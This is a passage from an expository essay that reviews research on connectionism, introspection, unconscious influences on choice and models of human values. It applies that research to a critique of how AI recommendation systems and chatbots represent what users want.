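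Evidence that a process is non-conscious is therefore not evidence that it is subconceptual, or vice versa. Smolensky points out that the symbolic tradition and his own agree that intuition is unconscious but disagree about whether it works with concepts. Experiments showing that people have motives they don't notice cannot settle that disagreement.

The difference also matters for building a better video feed. If the woman is putting off the morning because she dreads a meeting, somebody could suggest this to her and she could agree or disagree. But if thousands of small features hold her attention, nobody could put the reason into a sentence for her to consider. She could only look at the effects, such as being tired the next day, and decide whether she wants them.

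### Can a network think in sentences?

The best-known objection to connectionism as a theory of thought came from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also published in 1988. They observe that thought is systematic, meaning that a person who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. In a symbol system, both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different arrangement, so a system that can form one can form the other. A network could have weights that allow one thought and not the other, and connectionism by itself does not explain why human minds are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the cognitive level, though they allow that such a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

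If they are right, premise 2 is much weaker. Thoughts would consist of concepts after all, and an AI designer could mostly ignore the network, as someone typing a letter can ignore the computer's wiring.

Smolensky replied that the objection applies only to networks in which a single unit stands for a whole concept, because a pattern across many units has parts. Using an example from Zenon Pylyshyn himself, he subtracted the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder represents coffee as it appears in a cup, including features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would leave a somewhat different pattern. The network has no single symbol for coffee that stays the same in every context, but the patterns overlap enough to have similar effects.

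In a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that if the parts of the patterns explain how people think, the network is implementing a symbol system, and that if they don't, it is an accident that thought looks structured. Smolensky answered that an explanation can be approximate. Newtonian mechanics explains the path of a ball even though quantum mechanics is more exact, and the overlapping coffee patterns function almost like a repeated symbol.

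Smolensky later made the proposal more precise. To represent "Frodo lives", he multiplies every number in the pattern for Frodo by every number in a pattern for "subject", does the same for "lives" and "predicate", and adds the results. The same method can represent Frodo as the one who loves or the one who is loved. This answers much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, but Smolensky concedes to them that what such a network computes can have a perfectly precise description in symbols. He claims only that the process by which it computes the result has no such description.

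Today's language models are neural networks, and they easily handle simple sentences with John and Mary in either order, so networks can evidently learn a good deal of systematic behaviour. But these models learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who already think systematically, and their success does not explain why people think that way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also object, and this is harder to answer, that network theories are not alone in using features finer than concepts. Symbolic theorists had long used them to analyse speech sounds and visual scenes. Alan Prince and Steven Pinker made the same point in their commentary on Smolensky. Smolensky agreed that how fine the features are and what type of computation is used are separate choices, and said he had deliberately discussed only some of the combinations. So evidence that people rely on features they cannot name does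 not rule out that they are following rules.

### Being told something once

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring. In his commentary on Smolensky, he doubted that the networks of the day could model it, because they were hard to extend. The room network could not learn that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, because its inputs described one room at a time. Smolensky agreed that this criticism seemed correct for existing models, though he described ways to represent relations between things.

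McCarthy's other example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told once that in Chinese names the letter Q sounds like "ch" and X like "sh" can use this immediately. McCarthy thought that people clearly don't do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections.

Smolensky answered that the speaker stores the new rule in the conscious rule interpreter. The intuitive processor handles the English words but can't pronounce an unfamiliar name, so the slower rule has time to apply. With practice, the intuitive processor's weights adjust until the rule is no longer needed. This answer can be tested. If it is right, speakers should at first be aware of using the rule, and another conscious task should disrupt them. They should also make many more mistakes if the rule changes the sound of a familiar letter such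 as T, because the intuitive processor will usually produce the old sound before the rule can apply.

So thoughts that a person can state matter even in the subconceptual account. If the woman tells herself to stop at midnight, that rule can change what she does tonight, with no retraining. But following the rule is slow, and it competes with a habit she has practiced for many nights. A designer who ignored her stated wish would also be leaving out part of her mind.

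### Are there any wants?

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought the consequences were more radical than Smolensky realised. In his commentary, he compares mental symbols to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed to be heat. The theory of caloric made useful predictions, but scientists replaced it with a more accurate theory that had no such fluid. In another of Stich's examples, someone retrains a network to change its answer to one question, whether a hippie touched a debutante. Weights typically shift throughout the network, and no stable cluster of units represents the statement both before and after. If such networks turn out to be better models of the mind, he concludes, mental symbols do not exist. He adds that the everyday psychology people use to explain each other's behaviour would also be in serious trouble, but leaves that argument for another occasion.

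Smolensky used the same history in his reply. Scientists abandoned caloric but kept thermodynamics, and the new theory explained why the laws of thermodynamics work. He expects symbols to survive in the same way, as approximate descriptions of what a network does.

The critics of AI need Smolensky's milder view to be right. On that view, people have wants, but these are approximate and change somewhat with context, as the coffee patterns do. Wants are part of everyday psychology, and if there are none, there is nothing to compare the system's target with in premise 4.

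Treating conceptual descriptions as approximations also supports the engineers who use them. If "she prefers this clip to that one" is an approximation, it may be good enough for many purposes. Smolensky says an important task for his kind of theory is to work out when the conceptual description holds and when it fails. The existence of a finer level does not show that the description fails in the situations where AI systems rely on it, so the critique needs separate evidence of that.

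### The machine and its picture of the user

The neural networks in today's chatbots and recommendation systems descend from this work. Engineers still train hidden units with backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986 and which Smolensky discusses. He also considered predicting missing information an especially important goal for such systems, and language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. A language model represents the word "coffee" as a long list of numbers that changes with the words around it, much as he proposed.

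Most current networks pass signals forward through layers instead of settling into a state of high harmony, and they are much larger than the earlier networks that did. Engineers chose them because they perform well, so their success is at best indirect evidence about human intuition.

A network that recommends videos may represent a viewer as several hundred numbers, none of which means "tired" or "lonely", and fit them to thousands of her small reactions. This description of her is subconceptual, and it may predict her next tap better than she could. Critics therefore cannot simply say that AI has no subconceptual processing.

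Her wants enter the system through the engineers' choice of what to measure and reward (premise 3). The same is true of chatbots, whose reward models are also networks. The machine can therefore be subconceptual while its designers' model of the user is not. The designers could make the network ten times larger and much better at predicting what she will do at one in the morning, and still treat watching time as what she wants.

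## Evidence on judgement and choice without awareness

Smolensky left open how often people are wrong about why they act. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1970s, and their results bear on premise 2 of the critique, which holds that much of what moves people, and much of what matters to them, goes on without their awareness. The premise combines three claims:

- People misreport the causes of their choices.
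- People can learn and decide from information they cannot report.
- Non-conscious processing is wise, or closer to what people value than their deliberate thinking is.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The woman with the phone may be mistaken about why she kept watching, and she may have picked up a pattern in the feed that she couldn't describe. Both could be true even if this non-conscious processing doesn't produce better judgements than her conscious thinking.

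### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a bias towards the right.

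In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

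Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as they would explain a stranger's. If so, people should be right when the true cause is plausible, and outsiders should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women rated a job applicant after reading her file, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. For ratings of her intelligence, the readers' accounts of what had influenced them correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. Guesses by people who had never seen the file correlated at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their accounts correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects, and the outsiders were about as inaccurate. Each correlation is based on only five details, so the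 exact figures mean little. The correlations also use averages across readers, which could hide individuals who knew quite well what had swayed them.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some of their subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't show that people could never report accurately, for example if they were told beforehand to watch their own thinking.

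Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a more basic objection to the stockings study, which they take from a 1978 critique by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Shoppers usually examine goods one at a time, from left to right. If they compare each pair with the previous one and prefer the newer pair unless it is worse, they will always choose the rightmost of several identical pairs. On this account, the shoppers chose by quality, and position only determined which pair they examined last. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her choice.

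The objection explains why the shoppers talked about quality, but they were still wrong to believe that the last pair was better. A shopkeeper who wanted to know why that pair sold best would learn more from its position on the table than from anything the customers said.

Choice blindness experiments avoid the dispute about position, because the experimenters know which option each person picked and can check the explanation against it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The total was at most 26%, including every switch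 that people said afterwards they had spotted. Unlimited time and dissimilar faces did not raise immediate detection above 27%.

On average, people explained choices they had not made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as choices they had made. Some cited a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn.

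Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards counted against the possibility that participants had noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar trick with jam and tea, in which people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

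A person who praises the dark hair of a woman they rejected cannot be getting that reason from a memory of the choice. The psychologist Nick Chater takes results like this as a sign that there are no hidden depths to report on. But these results don't show that the original choice had a non-conscious cause. Someone could know why they pointed to the first face and forget seconds later because nothing depended on the choice. People may be harder to fool about which of two jobs they had accepted.

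Researchers have also asked professionals how much weight they give to each piece of information. In one study that Newell and Shanks describe, the weights that 13 stockbrokers claimed to use correlated at only 0.34 with the weights that best explained their picks. But weights are hard to quantify, and people may find it easier to recognise their own. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later they looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights behind their own decisions, and selected the three that seemed closest. Their own chart was among the three about half the time, compared with a quarter expected by chance. So the doctors had some, though limited, knowledge of their own judgement.

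The most recent large test supports the view that people know how they make their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with a total of 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, and each option had nine listed attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a plot. The researchers fitted models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and compared these estimates with the person's own account. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Around half the people in the housing studies had used a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy. Without them, the averages for homes fell only to 0.75 and 0.82.

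Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, described the participant's decision process less accurately than the participant did. That contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction about outsiders. Morris and colleagues also suggest why some earlier studies found so little self-knowledge. Only 40% of their participants weighed all the attributes, as researchers had assumed everyone does. The rest used shortcuts, and a person who truthfully reports a shortcut will seem mistaken to a researcher whose model doesn't include it.

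In these studies, though, the screen showed every attribute, and the researchers asked about exactly those. Someone choosing a home in these conditions comes close to the reasoner in the Cartesian model. The researchers did not test whether participants would have noticed an influence that was not on the list, like the position of the stockings. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because people can accurately report the considerations they knowingly weigh and still miss influences they would never think of as reasons. A video feed is more like the stockings study, since it gives the woman the next clip without a list of attributes.

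It may be possible to train people to notice more of what influences their judgements. In one test proposed in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, people would practise attending to their own thoughts and then rate things they like partly because they have seen them before, an influence people don't usually report. If they did report it after training, that would mean they could have noticed it all along but had not been attending to it.

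### Learning without being able to say what

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber had students memorise strings of letters. He did not tell them that a small set of rules, an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. He then told them there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into those that obeyed them and those that didn't. They got nearly 80% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but they could not state the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

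Newell and Shanks reply that people may do well at this task without having learned the grammar. They may have noticed fragments, such as two letters that often come together, or compared each new string with ones they remembered. If so, asking them for the grammar is the wrong test, because they did not use the grammar. In a better test in 1984, Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marked fragments were enough to account for how well people sorted the strings.

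Some evidence does support Reber. Later researchers found that people beat chance even on strings where they said they were guessing. Patients with amnesia, who have trouble recognising the strings they studied, sort new ones about as well as other people do. So people probably learn something they can't fully report, but what they learn is much simpler than a grammar.

The Iowa gambling task seemed to provide stronger evidence, because it showed people making decisions. In the 1997 version, Antoine Bechara and colleagues had players turn over 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried such heavy penalties that players lost $25 a card on average. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, so players gained $25 a card on average. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, the researchers asked the players what they knew and felt about the game.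 They claimed that players began to favour the good decks before they could say which decks were good. They also found that players began to sweat slightly more before taking a card from a bad deck, and interpreted this as a bodily warning that guided the choice.

According to Newell and Shanks, the early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant in Bechara's own data. Two replications found no such preference. Tiago Maia and James McClelland, who ran one of them, also tested a second group of players in 2004 with more specific questions. These players rated each deck, estimated what ten cards from it would bring, and named the deck they would keep if they could use only one. By card 20, 85% of them named a good deck. In Bechara's study, no player had shown such knowledge before card 30, and the average player took until card 50.

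Maia and McClelland also corrected a flaw in the scoring. Bechara had placed few penalties among the early cards of the bad decks, so a player who favoured one of those decks at the start might have been choosing sensibly. Maia and McClelland therefore judged each choice by the player's wins and losses up to that point. On this measure, the players' reports were, if anything, more accurate than their choices.

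The timing of the sweating also counts against Bechara's interpretation, because a warning that comes after choices have improved cannot have caused the improvement. Newell and Shanks report that awareness began at around card 20, good choices at around card 40 and the difference in sweating at around card 80, though in one study the difference in sweating appeared at card 30.

A defender of Bechara could object that detailed questions every few minutes make people work out what they would otherwise only have sensed. This is hard to rule out, since testing awareness involves asking people about it in some way. In a different judgement task, people who rated the evidence on every trial were no more accurate than people who didn't, which is weak evidence against the objection.

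Another team had players bet on each card instead of answering questions. These players chose well from about card 40 but did not bet more on the good decks until card 70. The 30-card gap could reflect unconscious skill or caution, since cautious people may bet low even when they are fairly sure. When Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks later removed that reason for caution, the bets closely followed the choices.

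The clearest cases of people using information they can't report come from perception. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists, describes blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess where an object is or whether it moved, they do better than chance. The essay also mentions baseball players who anticipate a pitch from small movements of the pitcher's body, often without knowing what they are responding to. Some philosophers dispute that even blindsight patients lack visual awareness, and think they have faint vision that they hesitate to call seeing.

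Newell and Shanks mostly leave such cases aside, because by a decision they mean a person's selection of one action from several. That is reasonable for their purpose, but premise 2 is about anything that influences what people do. If a sudden movement at the start of a clip catches the woman's eye and she is still looking ten seconds later, the service logs the ten seconds, even though she may never have decided anything in Newell and Shanks's sense.

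Non-conscious reasoning seems to be possible but very limited. In a 2012 experiment, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people an if-then statement about numbers, then flashed the "if" part too briefly for them to see it. People responded faster to a number that matched the conclusion, as though they had drawn the inference. More complicated arguments did not have this effect. The statement used ordinary concepts, so the result somewhat supports Augusto's view that a process can be non-conscious without being subconceptual.

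Banks (2021), in *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought*, reviews work on reasoning, judgement and creativity and finds three mechanisms behind unconscious thought. Practice makes a procedure automatic, rewards attach good or bad feelings to things, and one idea activates related ideas. All three depend on past experience. Banks argues that they work very well in familiar situations but are not enough when a problem requires combining concepts in a new way. This account fits a habit of late-night watching, which a series of small rewards could build without any hidden planning.

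### How a test can miss awareness

Bechara's open questions show how a poor test can make people seem unaware of something they know. Newell and Shanks think that this has happened throughout the field, and they set four requirements for an adequate test:

- **Reliability:** the result should not depend on extraneous things, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern the information people actually used. Asking for Reber's grammar fails this requirement if people sort by fragments.
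- **Immediacy:** the test should come during the task or straight afterwards, before people forget.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the same cues in front of them as when they made the choice.

Even a test that meets these requirements can be too short to detect faint awareness. Researchers usually argue that people are unaware of something because their scores on an awareness test do not differ significantly from chance. Suppose a test has 20 two-choice questions, and somebody is just aware enough of the right answers to get 60% of them right in the long run. At the usual 5% level, a score counts as better than guessing only if it is 15 or more, which this person will reach only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, a researcher who treats a non-significant result as proof of unawareness would wrongly classify them as unaware.

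Awareness tests can miss awareness when they include too few people. In 2016, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks examined 73 studies of a task in which people find a target on a screen faster when its surroundings repeat. Most of the awareness tests in these studies gave null results, which the original researchers usually took to mean that the learning was unconscious. When Vadillo and his colleagues pooled the tests, participants recognised the repeated displays better than chance.

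Boredom, like a short test, can make people seem less aware of what they saw than they were. In a 2007 study, Ran Hassin and colleagues flashed an Israeli flag at Israelis for 16 milliseconds before asking them political questions. The researchers reported that the flag changed participants' answers and even how they voted in a general election. In a separate test, participants could not tell the flag from a scrambled version. But Michael Pratte and Jeffrey Rouder found that people give up on tests this hard. When they mixed in easier images to keep people trying, people got better at identifying the hard ones.

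A more serious problem for social priming, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change behaviour without people knowing, is that several of its best-known effects have not replicated. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words related to old age. Newell and Shanks list three failures to replicate this. In one of them, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues also tested awareness of the theme by asking participants to choose among four pictures of types of people, and found that those who had read the words were more aware of it than those who hadn't. Another well-known study reported that recalling an unethical act makes people more likely to take an antiseptic wipe. Four attempts to replicate it failed.

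Newell and Shanks conclude that unconscious influences on decisions are limited, if they exist at all. Several commentators thought this went too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against inferring that decisions have no unconscious influences and never could. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome Newell and Shanks's advice on method but reject their scepticism.

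An insensitive test cannot show that people were unaware, but the commentators have a point that failing to demonstrate unawareness doesn't show that people were aware. Even when a careful test finds that people know something about the good decks, that knowledge may not have produced their choices. Newell and Shanks have shown that much of the evidence is weak, but we still don't know how much of ordinary choice happens without awareness.

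### Is the unconscious a better judge?

The critics who want AI to serve a deeper self need evidence that non-conscious processing exists and that it is a good guide. The best-known evidence for the second claim came in 2006 from the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues, who called their finding "deliberation without attention". In one experiment, participants read a long list of facts about four cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Half of them then thought about the choice for four minutes, while the rest solved anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Dijksterhuis argued that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, while unconscious thought can weigh them all.

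The experimenters had decided which car was best, and they gave cup holders the same weight as fuel economy, so someone who cared a lot about fuel economy could choose a car the experimenters ranked lower and still get the one that suited them better. When Ben Newell and colleagues asked people how much each feature mattered to them, most had chosen the car that best matched their own answers, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or decided immediately.

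Deliberation may also have done badly because people had to keep thinking for a fixed time about facts they could no longer see. In a study by John Payne and colleagues, people who could think for as long as they liked did as well as those who had been distracted. Many people may also decide while still reading the list, in which case the anagrams only delay their answer. Experiments would show that unconscious thought adds something only if distracted people did better than both those who deliberated and those who decided immediately. Newell and Shanks found few experiments with this result.

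A 2011 study by Marius Usher and colleagues is harder to dismiss because the best option was based on each participant's own values. Participants first rated how important each feature was, and a computer then built a set of options in which one was best for that person. Almost 70% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with fewer than 30% of those who deliberated. The study had no group that decided immediately, so the result may show only that the deliberators did badly.

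In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published a meta-analysis and a replication with 399 participants, far more than in the typical earlier study. They designed the replication to meet the conditions that the theory's supporters considered most favourable, but distraction gave no advantage. In the meta-analysis, the advantage appeared only in studies with small samples, as expected if researchers publish positive results that arose by chance and leave other results unpublished. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014), a commentary on Newell and Shanks, had already concluded that there was no convincing evidence of superiority.

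Evidence from experts doesn't support the theory either. Silvia Mamede and colleagues gave doctors complex cases to diagnose. Experienced doctors who deliberated using a structured procedure were more accurate than those who were distracted, and 50% more accurate than those who answered at once. Novices who deliberated did worse than those who answered at once, which suggests that deliberation helps people who have the relevant knowledge.

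A 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, and his colleagues supports a more modest case for gut feeling. Students chose a poster to take home, and some first had to write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those who gave reasons tended to choose different posters from the others and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson proposed that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then choose to match, which resembles Stein's complaint that AI designers capture only what people can verbalise. If he is right, a feedback form that asks users to justify each rating could make the ratings worse. The study was small, though, and only involved posters. It shows that having to explain a feeling can interfere with it, but the students who wrote nothing were presumably aware of which poster they liked.

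### How much of premise 2 stands

The best-supported part of the premise is that people sometimes confidently misreport why they made a choice. The 2025 results narrow this to influences that people would not think of as reasons. There is also decent evidence that people can learn from and respond to things they can't report, but it is stronger for perception and simple associations than for decisions. The idea that non-conscious processing is wise has the least support, and anyone who wants to equate a person's real values with that processing will need a different argument.

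The hardest part of the premise to test is how much judgement and choice happens without awareness. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in the hope that people would explain their behaviour wrongly, and Morris and colleagues gave people a neat list of attributes. Neither approach can show what share of everyday choices people would explain correctly. That share probably varies a good deal between settings, and field data from online platforms are better evidence about feeds than the stocking experiment is.

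The experiments give a designer some idea of which questions are worth asking. If the service asked the woman whether she prefers cooking clips to football, she would probably answer accurately. But if it asked what kept her up until 1 a.m., she might say that the clips were good and not mention that each clip began before she had decided to watch it.

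## Rival models of the person and where each locates values

People are unaware of some of the causes of their behaviour, but that does not settle which of those causes, if any, count as values. Premise 4 of the critique, that AI systems optimise something other than what people value, depends on an account of what people value and where an engineer could find it. Researchers who model the mind disagree about both. Depending on the model, the woman's night of videos satisfied her values or went against them, or she had no settled values about it.

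### A ranking of outcomes

Economists usually model a person as a rational chooser who ranks all possible outcomes and takes the best option. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this model its mathematical form by imposing four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. The person can compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and they regard some gamble that yields either A or C as just as good as B. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both A and B does not reverse their preference.

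Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a full night's sleep has utility 10 for the woman, a short night 6 and a sleepless night 0. She would then be indifferent between a guaranteed short night and a gamble with a 60% chance of a full night's sleep and a 40% chance of no sleep.

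In the rational-choice model, a value is a number that summarises a person's choices. The person need not know this number, and it need not correspond to anything in their brain. The mathematics requires choices to be consistent, but it does not require people to know their own minds or reason before choosing. The rational chooser therefore need not fit the Cartesian picture, which assumes both, even though it looks like the purest case of it.

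Under this model, she preferred each next clip to sleep, because she could have put the phone down after any clip and didn't. Her regret in the morning is, on this view, either a new preference or just talk. An economist can add that people discount the future steeply, so she ranks sleep above the next clip at noon and below it at midnight. But no stable utility function covers both rankings.

People's choices also change with the wording. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, only 22% did. According to *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases*, non-human primates show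 equivalent biases. A ranking of outcomes cannot depend on how somebody describes them, so at least some of these answers don't express such a ranking, and the choices alone don't reveal which answers those are.

### Making the best of a limited mind

Resource-rational analysis keeps the utility function but does not require people to maximize it perfectly. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies "that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources". The idea came from AI, where Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined in 1995 what it means for a program to be the best possible one for its hardware. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that it can explain how the same minds can be so skilled and yet seem so irrational.

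Invented numbers show how this would apply to the feed. Suppose stopping to think takes the woman 1 unit of effort and has a 10% chance of changing her mind, and skipping the next clip would gain her 5 units. The expected gain from thinking is 0.5, less than the effort, so she should watch without thinking. If she were deciding whether to watch for another hour, with 60 units at stake, the expected gain would be 6 and she should think. But a service that divides the hour into dozens of clips only ever presents her with the decision about the next clip.

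Here her value is still a utility, and her shortcuts sit between it and what she does. An engineer could try to recover the utility by modelling the shortcuts, but would have to choose how heavily to count the effort of thinking as well as the utilities. If that effort were set at 0.4 units instead of 1, the same night would be a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort. Lieder and Griffiths use optimality to narrow down the mechanisms that could explain a given observation, which their abstract says are infinitely many. Without an independent measure of effort, though, an analyst can make almost any behaviour appear optimal.

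### Two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theory explains the night as a failure of slow thinking to intervene. Researchers have distinguished fast, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking since the 1960s, and *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* describes how far the distinction has spread through psychology, economics and philosophy. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the labels System 1 and System 2, which Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous.

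The popular version puts a small Cartesian reasoner in System 2 to supervise an unruly System 1. Stanovich and his colleague Jonathan Evans do not accept this. They now speak of types of processing, because "System 1" lumps together many unrelated processes. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes Type 1 processes as autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their triggers appear and make little demand on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. In Type 2 processing, people use working memory to think about hypothetical situations. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post about this debate, gives the example of someone who imagines knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without coming to believe that the apple has fallen.

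The same post argues that slow thinking consists largely of fast steps. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 might get 240 for ten 24s almost automatically, hold it in memory, work out 168 for the other seven and add the two. Type 2 systems have no inner agent in charge of them, and Evans has compared them to ad hoc committees that some rapid, preconscious process puts together for a task.

In the late-night case, a face or a sudden movement holds the woman's attention, while picturing herself at her desk in the morning takes slower, Type 2 thinking. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* describes one common version of dual-process theory, in which fast responses stand unless slower thinking overrides them. Because the clips start by themselves, she has few occasions to override her fast responses.

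Dual-process theory does not say that the woman's values belong to the slow (Type 2) process, though some models of platform users assume they do. Evans called it a fallacy to judge whether an answer is correct by the type of process that produced it, since people can apply a bad rule slowly and a sports fan can predict results well at speed. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that some logical intuitions now count as Type 1, which leaves less for the distinction to explain. Placing the woman's values in Type 2 thinking adds a moral view that what she endorses after reflection has more authority than what she does without it.

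David Melnikoff and John Bargh think that mental processes don't divide into two types. Psychologists commonly describe Type 1 processes as unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and Type 2 processes as the opposite. In 2018, Melnikoff and Bargh pointed out that nobody had shown these features to go together, and they gave examples of processes that mix the two sets. A skilled typist does not monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without meaning to. In another example, a puzzle says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. They can't help it, but the wrong answer occurs only to people who intend to solve the puzzle. *Dual Process Theory* notes that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, of which a strict two-type theory permits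 only two.

Pennycook and colleagues (2018), who included Evans and Stanovich, replied that dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and that careful theorists had already given up the longer list of differences. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh quoted members of that group still describing Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow. They also argued that a defining feature can't be used to predict anything if it doesn't correlate with other features.

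That last point seems too strong, because the theory does make a prediction. If Type 2 thinking depends on working memory, making people remember a string of digits should disrupt it and leave Type 1 processes alone. But a theory this modest gives a designer little to work with. A designer who knew that a tap came quickly could not conclude that it was unintended, or that the woman would disown it.

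### Planning, habit and reflex

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. Neuroscientists use its algorithms to model how animals and people choose, and usually distinguish three kinds of control. Under planned control, a person works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. Under habitual control, they repeat actions that brought reward before in the same situation. Pavlovian control consists of reflexes, such as approaching something that signals food or freezing at a threat. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* relates Pavlovian control to programs whose designers fix the best response in advance.

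The difference between planned and habitual control shows when a reward loses its worth. Planned behaviour changes at once. Habitual behaviour continues until the person or animal has had new experience of the poorer reward, as *Devaluation and sequential decisions* explains. A standard learning rule makes this precise:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 10, and the food it earns then becomes worthless. A rat that plans can work out that the lever leads to food now worth 0, and stop pressing. A rat relying on habit has only the stored value of 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, that value falls to 8 after one press that brings worthless food, 6.4 after two and 5.12 after three. But looking up a stored value takes far less computation than planning, according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*.

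Experimenters typically train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat their fill or make the food sickening. They then return the rats to the lever without any food, so that the rats cannot learn anything new. The rats press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was long, and researchers call this persistent behaviour a habit.

This effect has been much harder to produce in people. In a 2009 study of 31 people by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, those who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who had trained for one day cut back. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five attempts to produce such a result, and extra training made no difference in any of them. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, students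 pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes.

Later teams who repeated Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of training, but suggested that many people had formed habits in a single day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that some participants still wanted the food. The study tested 107 students using money instead of snacks, so that the devalued response now lost them money. Training again made no difference, and most students adjusted. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the change in reward. An observer can easily mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit, so someone who looks at the woman's viewing log could wrongly decide that she is acting compulsively.

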